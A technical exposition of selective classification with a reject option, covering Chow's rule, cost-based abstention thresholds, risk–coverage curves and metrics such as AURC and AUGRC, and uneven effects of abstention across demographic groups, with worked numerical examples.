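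Tortorella reported that rejection raised the average utility, the benefits minus the costs, in all three settings, from 9.2 to 16.1, from −7.2 to −4.0 and from −40.0 to −26.1. But these pairs are not comparable, because the figures without rejection weight each class by its frequency, while the figures with rejection add the averages for diabetic and healthy women. With weights of 35% and 65%, the published rates give utilities with rejection of about 5, −4 and −11. Rejection therefore raised utility in the two settings with the costliest errors and lowered it in the other. Tortorella used only a fifth of the women for both drawing the curve and testing the rule, so chance may have strongly affected the cutoffs.

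Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007) compared Chow's rule and the ROC rule experimentally in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, and found Chow's inappropriate when the probability estimates are unreliable. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) accept that the rules are equivalent in theory, but cite that comparison and a 2006 study by Xie, Qiu and Wu as evidence that the ROC rule does better on real data. The ROC rule uses labeled cases to set its cutoffs, which corrects scores that run too high or too low. A designer could use the same cases to recalibrate the probabilities before applying Chow's rule. The evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust raw scores, but it only weakly supports choosing the ROC rule over Chow's rule with recalibrated probabilities.

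### More than two classes

With more classes the matrix is larger, but the classifier still picks the cheapest column, as Chow's 1957 machine did. Suppose that a patient's chest pain comes from a heart attack, acid reflux or a strained muscle, with these costs:

| True cause | Answer "heart attack" | Answer "reflux" | Answer "strain" | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
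| Reflux | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strain | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three patients then lead to three different actions. The probabilities are in the order heart attack, reflux, strain.

| Probabilities | Cost of "heart attack" | Cost of "reflux" | Cost of "strain" | Cost of referral | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 1.80 | 2.05 | 2.85 | 1.10 | refer |
| 0.02, 0.55, 0.43 | 1.96 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.02 | "reflux" |
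| 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 1.20 | 8.10 | 8.50 | 1.40 | "heart attack" |

Reflux is the most probable cause for all three patients. The classifier refers the patient with an 85% chance of reflux but answers "reflux" for the one with a 55% chance, because the patient it refers is more likely to be having a heart attack. For the third patient, it names a less probable cause because treating a heart attack as reflux would be so harmful.

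Each kind of rejection needs its own column. Hu credits Ha with "class-selective" rejection, in which the classifier narrows the possibilities to a few classes without choosing among them. It might rule out a heart attack and leave a family doctor to distinguish reflux from strain. If this partial answer costs 0.3 when the cause is reflux or strain and 20 when it is a heart attack, its expected cost for the second patient is 0.69, which is better than the 0.83 for "reflux". For the other two patients the partial answer is too risky, and the best action stays the same.

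### Putting the costs in one unit

A missed disease can take years off a patient's life, a false alarm causes worry, and a referral takes up a specialist's time. The rule depends only on the ratios between these costs, so the clinic has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed disease, but not how much money a life is worth. Statlog uses a ratio of five. A rejection cost of 0.3 means that ten referrals are as bad as three false alarms. People may disagree about such ratios, especially when the patient is harmed by a miss and the hospital pays for the specialist.

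Hu observes that the costs of errors may be known from the application but the costs of rejections generally are not, and suggests specifying the two thresholds directly. For example, a doctor might say that a patient with less than a 6% chance of disease can go home. This threshold is easier to discuss than an abstract cost, but it still depends on a judgment about costs. If a miss costs 5, the doctor has implicitly set the cost of a referral at 0.06 × 5 = 0.3.

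The ratio may also differ between patients. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes work with Zadrozny on problems where each case has its own error costs, which the designer must estimate along with the probabilities. If a miss costs 10 for a young patient and 5 for a very old one, the lower threshold is 0.03 for the first and 0.06 for the second.

Pietraszek found in simulations that the rejection costs strongly affected how often a classifier abstained. For designers who cannot estimate these costs, Pietraszek proposed limiting the share of abstentions or the average cost of the answers instead, and Guan and colleagues proposed a separate limit on abstentions for each class.

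A clinic with only rough cost estimates can check how much they matter. Raising d from 0.3 to 0.4 narrows the band from 0.06–0.70 to 0.08–0.60. With d at 0.3, doubling the cost of a miss from 5 to 10 lowers the bottom edge from 0.06 to 0.03 and does not change the top edge. If hardly any patients have a probability between 0.03 and 0.06, the clinic does not need to settle whether a miss is five or ten times as bad as a false alarm.

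## The trade between errors and abstentions

As the rejection penalty d rises, a machine that follows Chow's rule answers more cases and makes more errors. In 1970, Chow showed that errors replace rejections at a rate equal to d, so rejections alone are enough to calculate an optimum machine's error rate.

### The slope

Suppose a sorting machine handles 10,000 letters a day and rejects 2,000 of them at d = 0.10. The post office raises d to 0.11, and rejections fall to 1,900. The machine's decision changes only for the 100 letters with a conditional risk between 0.10 and 0.11. It now sorts these letters and should get 10 or 11 wrong.

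The smaller the change in d, the closer the exchange comes to exactly d errors for each rejection given up. If R is the rejection rate (the share of all cases on which the machine abstains), then for a very small change

ΔE = −d · ΔR.

At d = 0 the machine answers only the cases it is certain of, so E is zero. Adding up the small changes from there gives the whole error rate,

E(d) = Σ c · (drop in R as the cost passes c), for all c from 0 to d.

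For continuous measurements an integral replaces the sum. The right-hand side contains rejection rates and no errors.

If d rises by a tiny amount, the total cost, E + dR, rises by R times that amount, because each existing abstention costs that much more. The newly answered letters don't change the total, because at the threshold answering and abstaining cost the same. The total cost is therefore the area under the graph of R against the rejection cost, from 0 to d.

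Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, applied these formulas to a physics problem in which an experimenter receives one of two similar quantum states and must name it or decline. In one example, an experimenter who always answers is wrong about 31% of the time. At a rejection cost of d = 0.3, the best procedure declines about 72% of the time and is wrong about 4.3% of the time, for a total cost of 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.724 = 0.26. The area under the rejection graph up to 0.3 is also 0.26. The experimenter can choose how to measure the state, and the best measurement changes with d. The formulas still hold because they require only that the procedure has the lowest possible total cost at every d.

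### The uniform case

The formulas are easiest to check when there are two classes and P, the posterior probability of class 1, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A tenth of the cases then have P between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

For d up to 1/2, the machine abstains when P lies between d and 1 − d, so R = 1 − 2d and the coverage is 2d. When P is below d, the machine names class 2 and is wrong with probability P. These cases contribute ∫₀^d P dP = d²/2 to the error rate, and the cases above 1 − d contribute the same amount. This gives

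- error rate E = d²,
- selective risk = d²/2d = d/2,
- total cost = d² + d(1 − 2d) = d − d².

| Rejection cost d | Rejection rate | Error rate E | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% | 10% | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 9% | 15% | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 16% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |

At d = 0.1 the machine rejects 80 cases in 100, answers 20 and gets one of those wrong, for an average loss of 0.09 per case. The loss would be 0.10 if it abstained on everything and 0.25 if it answered everything, so on cases this hard, using the machine is only slightly better than not using one.

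We can check the slope by raising d from 0.10 to 0.11. The rejection rate falls from 0.80 to 0.78, and E rises from 0.0100 to 0.0121. The ratio of the two changes is 0.0021/0.02 = 0.105, halfway between the two values of d. The area rule also holds. R falls in a straight line from 1 at d = 0 to 0.8 at d = 0.1, so the area under it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Read from the bottom up, the table shows diminishing returns. The first 20% of cases the machine abstains on lower its error rate by 9 points, from 25% to 16%. The next four groups of 20% lower it by 7, 5, 3 and 1 points. This pattern is general because the machine abstains on its riskiest cases first, so each further abstention lowers the error rate by less.

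### Estimating errors without labels

Checking a machine's answers usually means paying someone to find the right ones. If the machine's posteriors are correct, the operator can instead estimate the number of errors by counting rejections at several values of d. Suppose the machine processes 1,000 letters and rejects 300 of them at d = 0.01, 200 at 0.02, 100 at 0.05 and 50 at 0.10. The 700 letters it answers at d = 0.01 each have at most a 1% chance of error, so the expected number of errors among them is at most 7. Raising d to 0.02 adds 100 answers, each with a 1% to 2% chance of error, and so 1 to 2 expected errors. Raising it to 0.05 adds another 2 to 5, and raising it to 0.10 adds 2.5 to 5 more. At d = 0.10, the operator should therefore expect between 5.5 and 19 errors in total.

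Using more settings narrows this range. In the limit, the operator adds up the conditional risks, 1 − m(x), of the letters the machine answers. Hellman and Raviv wrote the error rate in this form, as an integral over the distribution of the largest posterior.

Averaging risks can give a more precise estimate of the error rate than counting errors. Fukunaga and Kessell (1973), in *Nonparametric Bayes error estimation using unclassified samples*, used labeled examples to estimate the risk at each point of an unlabeled test set. With many labeled examples, the average of these risks varied less from sample to sample than an error count did. An error count varies more because each answer is either right or wrong, so chance affects the count even when every letter has the same risk. In the uniform case without abstention, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for a single right-or-wrong result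 and about 0.0208, or one ninth as much, for a single conditional risk. An estimate from 100 unlabeled cases would therefore be as precise as one from 900 labeled cases.

The method's weakness is that it depends on the posteriors. If a wiring fault made the machine print "1" for every 7 and "7" for every 1, it would still reject the same letters. The estimated error rate would not change, although nearly every answer would be wrong.

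Rejections can reveal some faults, however. A complete statistical model of the letters predicts how often the machine should reject at each d. In *Application of optimum error-reject functions*, Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) used these predictions to test such models on unlabeled samples. They also examined normal distributions whose parameters had to be estimated from data. In that case, error rates calculated from rejections were lower than the actual ones, and the quality of the results depended on the number of examples per measured feature.

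A common way to estimate a neural network's accuracy on new, unlabeled data is to average its top probabilities, which amounts to averaging the conditional risks. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that this estimate is too optimistic because modern networks tend to be overconfident. They use labeled validation data to adjust the probabilities separately for each class, because a network trained on uneven classes is often overconfident about the common ones and underconfident about the rare ones. On real-world classification tasks, this reduced the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. The adjustment still needs some labels, and it has to remain valid when the data change, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner.

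Language models vary widely in how accurate their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) tested 15 of them using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The best two models scored 0.103. Another scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 a calibrated random guesser would get, so an error rate calculated from its stated confidence would be of little use.

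### Three ways to state the goal

Many organizations can't put a number on d but can say what they want from the machine. A bank may insist that no more than 5% of automated answers be wrong. A hospital may have enough staff to review 40% of its scans, so that the machine must answer at least 60%. Franc and colleagues compared three versions of the designer's problem:

- minimize the total cost, given the rejection cost d,
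- maximize coverage while keeping selective risk at or below a cap,
- minimize selective risk while keeping coverage at or above a floor.

They call these the cost-based, bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models. They proved that the same kind of policy solves all three when the true probabilities are known. For each input, the machine finds the answer with the lowest expected loss. It gives this answer if the conditional risk is below a threshold α and abstains if the risk is above α. If the risk equals α, the machine may have to choose at random whether to answer. The theorem covers any number of classes and any loss.

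For all three goals, the machine must accept cases in order of risk, starting with the safest. The goals differ only in where it stops. Suppose it answers some letters with a 30% risk and abstains on equally many with a 10% risk. Answering the second set instead of the first would lower its selective risk without changing its coverage, so the original policy was not optimal under a floor on coverage. It was not optimal under a cap on selective risk either, because the lower risk leaves room under the cap for more answers.

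The stopping point is easiest to find when the designer knows d, because α then equals d. With a cap or a floor, α also depends on how many cases there are at each level of risk. In the uniform case, a coverage floor of 60% gives α = 0.3 and a selective risk of 15%. If the floor is only 20%, α falls to 0.1 and the selective risk to 5%.

Because the policies are the same, every cap or floor implies a rejection cost. A hospital with uniform cases and a 60% floor behaves as if one review were as bad as 0.3 errors. If another reviewer would cost the equivalent of 0.1 errors per scan, the hospital should hire one and lower the floor, because the riskiest answers the machine now gives are wrong 30% of the time.

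The theorem also applies to a classifier that the designer can't change, if the machine ranks cases by the expected loss of that classifier's own answers. The machine can rank them without calculating the size of that loss. Franc and colleagues define a "proper uncertainty score" as any score that is higher whenever the conditional risk is higher. A designer can use such a score for any of the three goals after moving the threshold to the matching point on the score's scale.

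### Ties

Random choice matters when many cases have the same risk. Suppose the machine's cases fall into three equal-sized groups, with error probabilities of 1%, 10% and 30%, and the bank caps selective risk at 5%. If the machine answers only the first group, its coverage is 33% and its selective risk is 1%. If it answers the first two groups, its coverage is 67% but its selective risk is 5.5%, above the cap.

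The best policy is to answer all of the first group and 80% of the second. The chance of error is 4 percentage points below the cap for each case in the first group and 5 points above it for each case in the second, so the machine can answer four cases from the second group for every five from the first. With 100 cases in each of the three groups, it answers 180 of 300, a coverage of 60%, and should make 1 + 8 = 9 errors, which is 5% of its answers.

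The machine can't predict which cases in the second group it will get right, so it may pick the 80% by lottery or by anything else unrelated to the right answer, such as the last digit of an account number. Customers in this group have equally doubtful cases, but some get an immediate answer and others wait for a clerk. A bank that considers this unfair has to accept 33% coverage or raise the cap to 5.5%.

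A minimum coverage can also fall in the middle of a group. If the bank wants at least half of the cases answered, the machine should answer all of the first group and a random half of the second, for a selective risk of 6/150 = 4%. With a known rejection cost, the machine never needs to choose cases at random. Even at d = 0.10, where answering a case in the second group has the same expected cost as abstaining, the total cost is 0.07 per case whether the machine answers all of the group or none of it.

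Exact ties almost never occur if the risks vary continuously, but they are common when a confidence score takes only a few values. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage of text, and compared several ways of scoring its confidence. The model used only eight different scores when it rated its own answers as it gave them, and 13 when it judged them in a separate call.

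A lottery works in the bank's example because the first group leaves room under the cap, but it doesn't work for every coarse score. No cutoff on the model's self-ratings produced answers that were 90% accurate, so even the highest-rated answers were wrong more than 10% of the time. A random selection of those answers would be wrong just as often.

### A cap is not a threshold

A 5% cap on selective risk limits the average chance of error over all answers, while the abstention threshold limits the chance of error on each answer. In the uniform case, the right threshold for a 5% cap is 10%, because a machine that answers whenever the risk is below 10% gives answers with risks spread evenly from 0 to 10%, which average 5%. A designer who mistakes the cap for the threshold and sets the threshold at 5% gets a selective risk of 2.5% and a coverage of 10%, half the coverage the cap allows. In the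 bank's example, the same mistake reduces coverage from 60% to 33%.

Franc and colleagues write the threshold as the cap plus a margin that is never negative. The margin is 5 points in both of these examples, but it can be much larger. Suppose a scanner's reading averages −2 for a printed 1 and +2 for a 7, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and the digits are equally common. A machine that answers whenever the risk is below 10% covers 93% of the digits, with a selective risk of 0.6%. If it answers everything, it is wrong 2.3% of the time. A 5% cap therefore allows it to answer every digit, including those with a reading of exactly 0, on which it is wrong half the time. The easy digits keep the average low. The cap does not protect a patient or customer with a hard case, and Alves and Vermeersch warn that accuracy targets of this kind are averages that guarantee nothing about an individual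 answer.

The opposite mistake is to set the cap equal to the rejection cost. If abstaining costs 0.05, a designer might let the machine answer as long as at most 5% of its answers are wrong. If the machine uses the full allowance, each answer costs 0.05 on average, the same as an abstention. The total cost is then 0.05 per case at any coverage, so the organization would do equally well to switch the machine off. In the uniform case, a machine following Chow's rule at d = 0.05 would answer 10% of the cases instead of 20% and lower the cost to 0.0475 per case.

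The two numbers can be far apart in practice. In the study by Alves and Vermeersch, the best scoring method was a small classifier that reads the language model's internal state. Accepting every answer it scored at 0.53 or higher gave 95% accuracy at 62% coverage. The difference arises partly because most of the accepted answers scored well above 0.53, and partly because the scores were too low, so that an answer scored at 0.53 was right more than 53% of the time. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses separate symbols for the cap and the confidence threshold, and searches a sample of labeled cases for the lowest threshold that meets the cap.

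The choice of goal also determines what happens when the cases become harder. Suppose the bank's three groups go from equal sizes to 20%, 40% and 40% of the cases. Under the 5% cap, the machine can answer only 40% of the second group, so its coverage falls from 60% to 36% and the clerks get more cases. Under a 60% floor, it has to answer all of the second group, so its selective risk rises from 5% to 7% and customers bear more errors. At a known rejection cost of 0.2, it answers the first two groups both before and after the change, so its decision on each case stays the same.

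Alves and Vermeersch observed this effect of a cap when they moved their system to six other sets of questions. The language model answered 65% of the new questions correctly, compared with 81% of the old ones. Even with a new threshold chosen on the new answers, coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 62% to 21%, so human reviewers would have had to check 79% of the answers instead of 38%.

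## Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve uses test cases with known answers to show how well a classifier's confidence score ranks cases from safest to riskiest. If the true risk of every case were available, a classifier could accept the safest cases first, but a real classifier has only the score, which may rank them in the wrong order. The cases may be images, questions for a language model, or whole tasks that an agent attempts.

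### Building the curve

To draw the curve, we sort the test cases by confidence score, highest first. We accept the first case, then the first two, and so on, recording the selective risk each time. Suppose a classifier answers five cases and, in this order, gets the third and fifth wrong. A perfect ordering would put both errors last.

| Cases accepted | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ordering |
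|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Accuracy describes only the last row, where both orderings give the same error rate. The other rows show what the operator gains from abstention. At 60% coverage, none of the predictions accepted under the perfect ordering are wrong, compared with a third under the classifier's own ordering.

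The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring scores between 0 and 1 leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, the curve can't show whether the scores are calibrated. Histogram binning, a recalibration method, can change the curve because it replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, and the classifier can then only choose at random among the tied cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* advises against using histogram binning for selective classification.

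The left end of a curve depends on very few cases. In a test of 1,000 cases, the selective risk at 1% coverage is calculated from only ten answers, so one more error raises it by ten percentage points.

### Finding the cheapest point

An operator with a minimum coverage or a cap on selective risk can find the best point by looking along one axis. With a known rejection cost d, it takes a short calculation. If r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c, the total cost per case is

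c · r(c) + d(1 − c).

For the five cases and d = 0.3, the cost is 0.30 if the classifier answers none, then 0.24, 0.18, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.40 as it answers one more case at a time. It should answer two, where the cost is lowest. An operator who chose the highest coverage with a selective risk below 0.3 would have it answer four, at a cost of 0.26.

The point with the lowest total cost is easier to see on a plot of the error rate E, which is c · r(c), against coverage. Points with the same total cost lie on a straight line of slope d, and the lowest such line that touches the curve does so where total cost is lowest. Stopping at three answers never minimizes total cost. Going from two answers to four raises E by 0.2 and coverage by 0.4, a slope of 0.5, so the two extra answers reduce total cost only if d is above 0.5.

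Geist and Wilkinson (1992) drew similar curves in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*. They worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had scored character-recognition systems on 58,646 handwritten digits. They plotted the systems' selective risk, which they called the error rate, against the rejection rate r. They also defined q(r), the probability that the next digit a system rejects is one it would have misread. An operator should keep rejecting digits as long as q(r) is above d.

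For most systems the results fitted the formula

q(r) = (e₀ − e_min)/r₀ · exp(−r/r₀),

where e₀ is the error rate without rejection, e_min is the level toward which E falls, and r₀ sets how quickly rejection loses its effect. IBM's entry had e₀ = 0.0349, e_min = 0.0016 and r₀ = 0.0523. The first digits it rejected therefore had a 64% chance of being wrong. This chance falls to 10% at a rejection rate of 9.7%, so an operator with d = 0.1 should stop there. E would drop from 3.5% to 0.7%, and the total cost per digit from 0.035 to about 0.017.

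Geist also read 10,000 of the digits by eye, rejected 1.22% as ambiguous, and misread 0.35% of the rest. That error rate was less than a quarter of the lowest that any machine reached at the same rejection rate. Most of the machines' errors were therefore not caused by illegible digits.

### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many methods often want a single number for each. The usual choice is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, which is the average of the selective risk over all levels of coverage. For the five cases it is (0 + 0 + 0.333 + 0.250 + 0.400)/5, or about 0.197. The perfect ordering has an AURC of 0.130, and the worst ordering, with both errors first, has 0.713. With many cases the average becomes an integral,

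AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc.

The AURC is the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random. In the earlier case, where the posterior probability is uniform between 0 and 1, the selective risk under Chow's rule is a quarter of the coverage, so the AURC is 1/8.

AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well its scores order the cases. If the scores are random, the selective risk is the same at every coverage, so the AURC equals the error rate at full coverage. A classifier with a 5% error rate and random scores therefore has an AURC of 0.05. This looks better than the machine's AURC of 0.125, even though that machine orders its cases as well as the available information allows.

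The average also includes levels of coverage that nobody would use. If a hospital needs its classifier to answer on at least 60% of scans, the curve below 60% coverage is irrelevant to it, but that part makes up most of the average.

A few confident errors can have a large effect too. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is a reweighted risk, in which some errors count more than others. According to Traub and colleagues, an error at rank t among n cases adds

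(1/n) · (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n)

to the AURC. Among 1,000 cases, an error at the very top adds about eleven times as much as an error at rank 500.

Traub and colleagues found a real example in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of two methods had higher accuracy and better ordering than the other but a worse AURC. It made four of its 446 errors with high confidence, and these caused peaks at the left of its curve. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may penalize a classifier for mistakes in the test data.

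### Excess AURC and AUGRC

One proposed repair compares the classifier with a perfect ordering of its own answers. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) defines excess AURC as

excess AURC = AURC − AURC\*, where AURC\* = (1/n) · Σ_{i=1}^{k} i/(n − k + i)

and k is the number of errors among the n answers. For the five cases it is 0.197 − 0.130 = 0.067.

The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of accuracy but only partly does. On a large test set, random scores have an excess AURC of −a ln a, where a is the accuracy, which is 0.010 at 99% accuracy and 0.216 at 75%. In the uniform case, Chow's rule has an accuracy of 75% at full coverage and an excess AURC of 0.091. Random scores on an easy problem can therefore have a lower excess AURC than the best possible scores on a hard one. Dividing by the value for random scores removes this advantage, but confident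 errors still have a large effect on the result.

Excess AURC can also improve when accuracy falls. If the classifier deliberately gets its fourth answer wrong, the errors become 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The ordering is now perfect, so the excess AURC falls from 0.067 to zero, although accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. Geist and Wilkinson report that one system in the NIST test similarly gave a deliberately illegal character as the answer for 90% of the digits it rejected. Those answers were certain to be wrong, which made its rejections look unusually efficient.

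Traub and colleagues proposed a different area, AUGRC, which averages the error rate E over coverage in place of selective risk. Let s be the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

AUGRC = ∫₀¹ E(c) dc = (1 − s) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

In the five cases, five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, so the AUGRC is (1/6) · 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12. This is the area under straight lines joining the values of E, starting from zero, whereas the average of the five values is 0.16. By this formula, AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or ordering improves and the other stays fixed. An error at the top of a long list counts about twice as much as one halfway down.

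Three classifiers with 20 answers each show the difference between the two areas.

| Classifier | Ranks of its errors | Accuracy | Pairs in correct order | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 20 | 90% | 50% | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| B | 10, 11 | 90% | 50% | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| C | 9, 10, 11 | 85% | 47% | 0.116 | 0.079 |

C is less accurate than A and orders its answers less well, but it has the better AURC because its most confident answers are all correct. AUGRC puts A ahead of C, but it gives A and B the same value, although they suit different operators. At 25% coverage, A is wrong on 20% of its answers and B on none. At 95% coverage, A is wrong on 5% and B on 11%. Like AURC, AUGRC combines accuracy with ordering and averages over every level of coverage. For applications that will use only part of the range, Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area over that part.

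The choice between AURC and AUGRC often changes which methods rank highest. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, and on five of them the top three methods changed when AUGRC replaced AURC. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. An operator who knows d can compare the methods' lowest total costs instead of using either area.

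### The noise-free limit

The curves above describe existing classifiers. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can guarantee from a limited number of examples. They described a selective classifier as a function f that gives an answer and a function g(x) that gives the probability of accepting input x.

They studied the noise-free case, in which one of the rules the learner is considering gives the right label for every input. At one end of the curve, the learner has to label every input, and at the other it must never be wrong, which they call "perfect learning".

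Suppose a depot calls a parcel "large" if it weighs more than some cutoff, and a learner knows that the cutoff is a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 10. The learner has seen a 3 kg parcel that was not large and a 6 kg parcel that was, so the cutoff must be 3, 4 or 5 kg. All three cutoffs agree on parcels up to 3 kg and on parcels above 5 kg, so the learner can classify those with certainty. It should abstain on the rest, such as a 4.5 kg parcel, because either answer would be wrong under at least one of the three cutoffs. No learner that is guaranteed never to err can therefore answer more cases.

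Chow's rule would never abstain on these parcels, because it assumes the cutoff is known, which makes every posterior probability 0 or 1. The learner's uncertainty comes from having too few examples to determine the cutoff.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that when the list of possible rules is finite, the share of cases on which the learner abstains under this strategy shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. There is no such guarantee in general when the list is infinite. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line or plane, they constructed a distribution of inputs on which any learner that must never err has to abstain on everything. Some other distributions, such as mixtures of normal distributions, allow a guarantee.

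The strategy is also practical for these linear classifiers. The learner adds the new case to the training data with one label, and then with the other. If a line can separate the classes both times, the training data doesn't determine the label, so the learner abstains.

Real labels are usually noisy, which rules out certainty. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv aimed instead to match the best available rule on the cases the classifier accepts. They showed that the share of rejected cases again shrinks with more examples. The exact strategy is hard to compute, so they tested an approximation, which consistently did better than rejecting the cases nearest the boundary between the classes.

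### The gap to a perfect ordering

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* examines why real classifiers fall short of a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If a classifier has accuracy a at full coverage, a perfect ordering of its predictions has selective accuracy 1 up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. The gap at each coverage is the perfect ordering's selective accuracy minus the classifier's own, and the average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

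The paper proves that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- noise, from accepted cases whose correct label is inherently uncertain,
- approximation error, from a classifier that falls short of the best possible answers,
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases,
- statistical error, from a limited number of test cases,
- other practical errors, from imperfect training or a change in the data.

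The sum is an upper limit on the gap, so its terms don't divide the gap into exact shares. At full coverage, for example, the gap is always zero, but the noise term in the uniform case is 25 points. At 60% coverage in the uniform case, a perfect ordering is always right and Chow's rule is right 85% of the time. This 15-point gap is all due to noise, and no classifier could close it, because the perfect ordering requires knowing in advance which uncertain answers will turn out to be right.

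In the paper's experiments, noisier labels and smaller networks both widened the gap. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced it the most. The researchers also trained a small additional network to predict errors from the classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-100 it did this better than the ordinary confidence scores, so those scores were missing useful information. On the easier CIFAR-10 it added little. The gap also widened when the data changed, including when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital.

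The researchers then tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model from 2025, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column below shows the excess AURC divided by its value for random scores at the same accuracy.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Share of the value for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
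| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

The larger model had a smaller gap on both tests, which the paper attributes to its greater capacity. But the last column hardly changes, so the improvement came from more correct answers, not from a better ordering of the answers.

Question difficulty made a much larger difference. For the smaller model on MMLU, the excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Random confidence scores have an excess AURC of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so the model's confidence on the noisiest questions was at best slightly more useful than random numbers.

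### Uneven effects across groups

A risk–coverage curve for all cases together can improve while the results for some people get worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this with five data sets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). One data set contains chest X-rays of patients who may have fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube. It may then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

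Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five data sets. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize hair color, it lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group. On three other data sets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others. In the fifth, MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

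Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose one group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is right on 84% of this group, and on 96% of the cases where its confidence is at least 1. In a second group, with mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation, it is right on 31% of all cases but on only 18% of those where its confidence is at least 1. They proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

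Groups that start above 50% accuracy can still fall behind. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. Training the classifier to reduce the loss in whichever group had the highest loss largely solved the problem, and accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as coverage fell. This method requires a group label for each training example, which the designer may not have.

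Later work found similar differences in other settings. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a classifier that predicted people's incomes abstained when it was uncertain. Its false-negative rates still differed between groups by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest difference between white men and Black women. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair cut the range to 20 points but improved overall performance slightly less. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such effects to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups.

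Abstentions may also fall unevenly across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that track what students know, at about 80% coverage. Abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but they rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper does not classify this as unfair, because it found no group with more abstentions than the difficulty of its cases would explain. A school that wanted equal rates would need a separate threshold for each age group.

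Broad categories can hide differences between the smaller groups within them, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing methods for checking only coarse groups. But smaller groups are harder to check because their curves are estimated from fewer cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* points out that an institution may also abstain deliberately on people it would prefer not to serve. The selective risk would not reveal this, since it counts only the cases the classifier answers.

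## Abstaining on estimated probabilities

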